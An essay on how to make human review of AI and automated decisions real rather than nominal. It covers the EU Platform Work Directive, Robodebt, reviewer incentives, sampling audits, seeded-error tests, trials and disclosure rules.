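A company can meet an access requirement by providing a link that nobody clicks. A log of opened files would show this, although opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it. Displaying the relevant passage beside each claim saves time, but if the AI system chooses the passage, the reviewer may never see a page it left out. Wider access also reduces privacy, because more people see patients' records or applicants' bank statements.

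### The freedom to say no

Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with the incomes benefit claimants had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. Reviewers are unlikely to use a formal power to reject if they expect trouble for using it.

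The EU's Platform Work Directive requires human oversight of the automated systems that manage people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, platforms must have enough people to oversee these systems and must give them the authority to override decisions. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), from the European network of equality bodies, points out that the overseers have special protection from adverse treatment, which covers an employee who thinks a driver should regain access to the app.

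The driver can test whether that employee did anything. According to the directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It may also have to change the system or stop using it. The deadline for correction runs from the decision, but the deadline for a reply runs from the worker's request, so a driver who complains ten days after a suspension may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

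Employing someone merely to click "suspend" is risky for a platform because courts can order it to disclose evidence, including confidential material. Data protection breaches of the rules on automated systems can also bring the GDPR's higher maximum fine, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The protection for overseers has a gap. If a platform worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. That provision covers people who perform platform work and does not mention overseers. Unless national law helps, an overseer who gets fewer shifts after overriding many suspensions may have to prove that the overrides were the reason. Protection also can't help if reviewers don't want to object, like the HR and banking professionals who put their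 employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before the deadline, three countries had passed the law and about half of the others were debating legislation, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The Commission has urged the late countries to act swiftly (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping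 new directive*).

A directive normally binds governments, so a driver in a country that is late in writing it into national law generally cannot enforce it against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR. It is also too early to know whether protected overseers override more bad decisions.

### Pay, and why override quotas backfire

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Paying per approval is worse than paying per item, because a reviewer who rejects something earns nothing for the time spent. Hourly pay removes the incentives to rush and to approve, but it doesn't reward attention, and a company can still stop hiring the slowest reviewers. Robodebt is good evidence against volume targets, but it does not show that reviewers on hourly pay catch more errors.

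An override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is useful to an inspector who compares it with the AI's measured error rate, but it makes a poor target. A regulator might try to discourage rubber-stamping by requiring reviewers to change, say, 5% of outputs, or 50 in every 1,000. If the AI gets 0.5% of those 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer has only five errors to fix and must alter at least 45 correct outputs. If the AI gets 20% wrong, the reviewer can correct 50 errors and let the other 150 through. An editor could also meet the quota by replacing "begin" with "start" in every twentieth article.

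Paying reviewers a bonus for each error they find causes a similar problem, because they will report doubtful ones. A company could pay only for errors that a second person confirms, but then it would have to pay that person too.

### Reasons for agreeing and second looks at approvals

Review software often requires an explanation only when someone rejects the AI's output, and the EDPS mentions this as an option. If an explanation takes two minutes and an approval takes one click, reviewers have an incentive to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. A useful reason refers to something in the file that an inspector can look up, such as "the March bank statement shows an income of €1,400, below the limit for this loan". California's SB 947 similarly requires corroborating evidence for some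 dismissals.

Written reasons have become easy to fake because a language model can produce fluent ones in a second. One warning sign is that a reviewer's reasons never mention anything beyond the AI's own explanation. Writing reasons is also slow. At two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 approvals would take 33 hours. The company could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of approvals, chosen after the reviewer approves each case. That would take about three hours, and reviewers would still have to read every case because they couldn't predict which ones they would need to explain.

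Auditors can also re-examine a random sample of approved cases. If a second reviewer finds four errors in 100 approvals, the best estimate is 40 errors per 1,000 approvals, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 98. An inspector learns far more from this estimate than from how often reviewers agree with the system, such as the 95% agreement rate that the EDPS reports for police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence.

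The second reviewer should judge each case without seeing the first decision. That makes the audit more expensive, because the company pays for two full reviews of every sampled case.

Auditing has limits whatever the sample size. By the time an auditor finds a wrongly refused loan, the applicant may have lost the house, and applicants outside the sample get no correction. The EDPS recommends checking high-risk cases more often and including different groups of people in samples. The auditor should draw the sample, because a company that chooses its own can leave out weeks with many errors. The paper also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate overseers and auditors so they don't grow too close to the organisation they check.

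### A worked audit

Suppose an inspector receives a log of 1,000 cases in which the reviewer made two corrections. A separate check of raw AI outputs has shown that the system gets 5% wrong, so the AI should have made about 50 errors in these cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of them would make about 40 corrections. If the system gets only 0.5% wrong, the same reviewer would make about four.

| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Corrections if the reviewer catches 80% | Corrections if the reviewer catches 20% | Chance that the 80% reviewer makes two or fewer |
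|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 10 | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 24% |

At a 5% error rate, two corrections are strong evidence of nominal review. Even a poor reviewer who caught only 20% of the errors would make two or fewer corrections just 0.3% of the time, if errors occur independently. The inspector should still ask about innocent explanations. For instance, reviewers may send bad drafts back to the AI, and the log may record only the approval of the new version.

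The conclusion also depends on the 5% figure. If it comes from 10 errors in a sample of 200 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.7% and 9%. But even at 2.7%, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would make about 22 corrections, so two corrections is still far too few.

At a 0.5% error rate, the log does little to help an inspector tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A good reviewer would make two or fewer corrections about a quarter of the time, and a poor one would make two or more about as often. The inspector could wait for several thousand more cases or plant some errors.

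Suppose the company plants 50 known errors and the reviewer catches 10. The catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%, so the inspector can confidently rule out a rate of 80%. If the reviewer caught two of ten planted errors, the catch rate would be the same, but the interval would be much wider, from about 6% to 51%. Even a perfect score can leave a wide interval. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor detected all 12 planted software defects for which it completed a judgement, and the interval ran from 75.8% to 100%.

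A reviewer who catches only 10 of 50 errors may have a reason other than laziness. The company should give the same material to a competent colleague who has plenty of time. If the colleague catches 40, the company should look at the first reviewer's workload, training and effort. If the colleague also catches only 10, the errors are probably too hard for this kind of review, and hiring a more diligent person won't help much.

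### Why seeded errors can flatter a reviewer

Airports already test screeners this way with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional dangerous items into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the approach because it both measures attention and helps maintain it. Screeners know that the tests exist, which seems fairer than testing them in secret.

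Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of varying severity into scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A company can therefore plant obvious mistakes, such as a patient aged 430, to get a flattering result.

Missing information is particularly hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where he had deleted information. Litvak adds that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. Both tests used AI reviewers, but people probably also find it harder to notice a missing drug warning than a wrong dose.

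Planting errors frequently can also make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding 50 errors to 1,000 cases that contain five real ones makes errors 11 times as common. A more realistic test might plant one error per 100 cases, but using all 50 would then take 5,000 cases. An editor who checks 24 articles a day would need about 208 working days. A team of 17 such editors could finish in just over 12 days, although their combined result might fail to reveal that one of them never reads anything.

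The best seeded errors are probably real mistakes that the system has made before, including omissions, chosen by someone outside the team. The test also has to measure how often reviewers needlessly change or reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 50 errors. The company also needs a reliable way to remove the seeded errors that reviewers miss. Otherwise it could publish a false article or deny someone care because of an error it planted.

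The cost is modest for a large company. At 20 minutes per article and €300 a day, reviewing 50 seeded articles costs about €625, plus the work of preparing them. For a clinic that reviews 200 AI-written letters a year, 50 seeds would make up too much of the reviewer's work. The clinic could send its reviewer to a shared test run by a professional association, but that would measure ability, not how the reviewer behaves on a busy day.

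### Testing the reviewers before relying on them

An organisation can test its reviewers before anyone's loan or treatment depends on them, as Green wants government agencies to do. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposed randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It argued that if a trial showed that people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The final Act does not require such trials.

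A simple trial would assign cases at random to the AI alone, a person alone, or a person with the AI, and compare the errors. If the person with the AI does no better than the AI alone, the reviewer isn't safeguarding against errors.

*READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether AI agents are reliable enough for a business to use. It also treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports one of its results, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, however, one needed human review of 39.2% of the work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews on 10,000 tasks. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy could badly underestimate how many reviewers to hire, and those reviewers would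 then have to rush.

A company can game the trial by using its best people when the caseload is light and replacing them with cheaper staff later. The result should apply only to the conditions tested, and a large change in the caseload, the staff or the AI model should require a new trial. Small organisations can't afford many trials, so the company that sells the AI system could run them and publish the reviewer qualifications and caseload under which the results hold. That company has an interest in good results, so someone else should be able to repeat the tests.

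Some systems should never be trialled. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, because a reviewer can't fix a system whose basic method is flawed.

### Disclosing AI use whether or not anyone reviewed it

All these remedies cost money, and a company that only wants a signature will look for the cheapest version. Lawmakers can instead require publishers to disclose substantial AI use in every case, so that hiring an editor no longer removes the label. The EU would have to drop its exemption for AI-written text that someone has examined for substance. Publishers would then pay for review only if they wanted better articles.

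This is the cheapest rule for a small organisation. It also makes the inspector's job easier, because the inspector only has to check whether the publisher used AI.

One drawback of this rule is that publishers must label AI text even when they have edited it carefully. Readers may also stop noticing a label that appears on almost everything. Lawmakers have to decide how much AI use counts, or publishers will have to label text in which AI only corrected a comma. And disclosure does little for someone whose loan an AI system has refused, because that person needs a correct decision or a way to challenge it.

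### Saying what the reviewer did

California's abandoned notice for patient messages would have said only that a human had reviewed them, which could mean anything from a glance to a week's work. A more informative notice would describe the review, for example "AI-written; an editor compared all figures with the council's budget". An outsider can test that claim and, if a figure is wrong, ask how the editor missed it. Laux's proposals, as the EDPS describes them, would similarly make organisations say whether their oversight is real or symbolic and publish test results on how well it works.

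Careful organisations get credit for their work when they state specifically what an editor checked. A publisher that falsely describes a check may break consumer protection law even if no AI rule applies. Writing the statement takes about a minute per article if the editor has done the work.

Such statements are weak because standard phrases spread quickly. Within a year, every website might claim that "a subject expert verified the content", and few readers would ask which expert or how. Lawyers may also advise clients to say as little as possible. A short official list of options, such as "read in full" and "checked against sources", would make statements easier to compare, but people could also tick the options more easily without thinking, so random audits would still be necessary.

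### Making the deployer prove the review

The deployer holds the logs, sets the caseload and knows the reviewers, while a rejected applicant usually has only a letter. This is a strong reason to make the deployer prove that a person really reviewed the decision. The EDPS goes partway by advising organisations to presume automation when their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The Amsterdam court reached a similar result in practice when Uber couldn't show what its risk team had contributed.

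The drawback is that a two-person lender might examine every application thoroughly and still lose because neither person wrote anything down. Large companies can hire compliance staff to produce impressive files, some of which record little actual review. Employers may also record reviewers' screens and keystrokes all day, which is unpleasant for the reviewers and doesn't show what they were thinking.

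The Platform Work Directive's rule on dismissals suggests a compromise. A rejected applicant would first have to show facts that point to nominal review, such as a refusal three seconds after the application arrived or a reply that ignored the main objection. The deployer would then have to prove that the review was real. Courts would also need the power to order disclosure, because applicants rarely have the time stamps. A small lender could answer with brief notes from the case and a recent seeded test. The directive already lets member states relax some duties for small platforms, for example by letting them update certain information once a year instead of every six months.

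### Dropping the human and regulating the outcome

Lawmakers could also replace the requirement for human involvement with a limit on errors or harm. An organisation could meet the limit with better software, more reviewers or fewer automated decisions, and would gain nothing by hiring someone just to sign off on the AI's output. This makes particular sense if the AI is more accurate than the people who would check it.

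*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how this might work for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. AI flags doubtful payments, people correct them, and the study counts how many jurisdictions reach a target error rate. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 24, because it could catch errors that the AI hadn't flagged. A simulation can't show how real caseworkers would perform, but an agency that had to meet such a target would have a financial reason to find out which checks work.

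An outcome rule works only if someone can measure the outcome. An auditor can compare a food-aid payment with the claimant's income, but people may not agree on whether an employer chose the best candidate. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. A hospital could meet a 1% error limit while its software consistently misdiagnosed patients with one rare disease. And if an error could cause severe harm, as a wrong drug dose can, having a person stop it is much better than imposing a fine afterwards.

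Small organisations would struggle to prove that they met the limit. A clinic that sends 200 AI-written messages a year with a true error rate of 1% would average two errors a year, but it could easily have none or four by chance. Regulators could judge the AI system on data from all its users and require each clinic only to report errors and follow the approved instructions. The clinic would save the cost of reviewing every message, but patients who received a wrong one would still need a person they could call.
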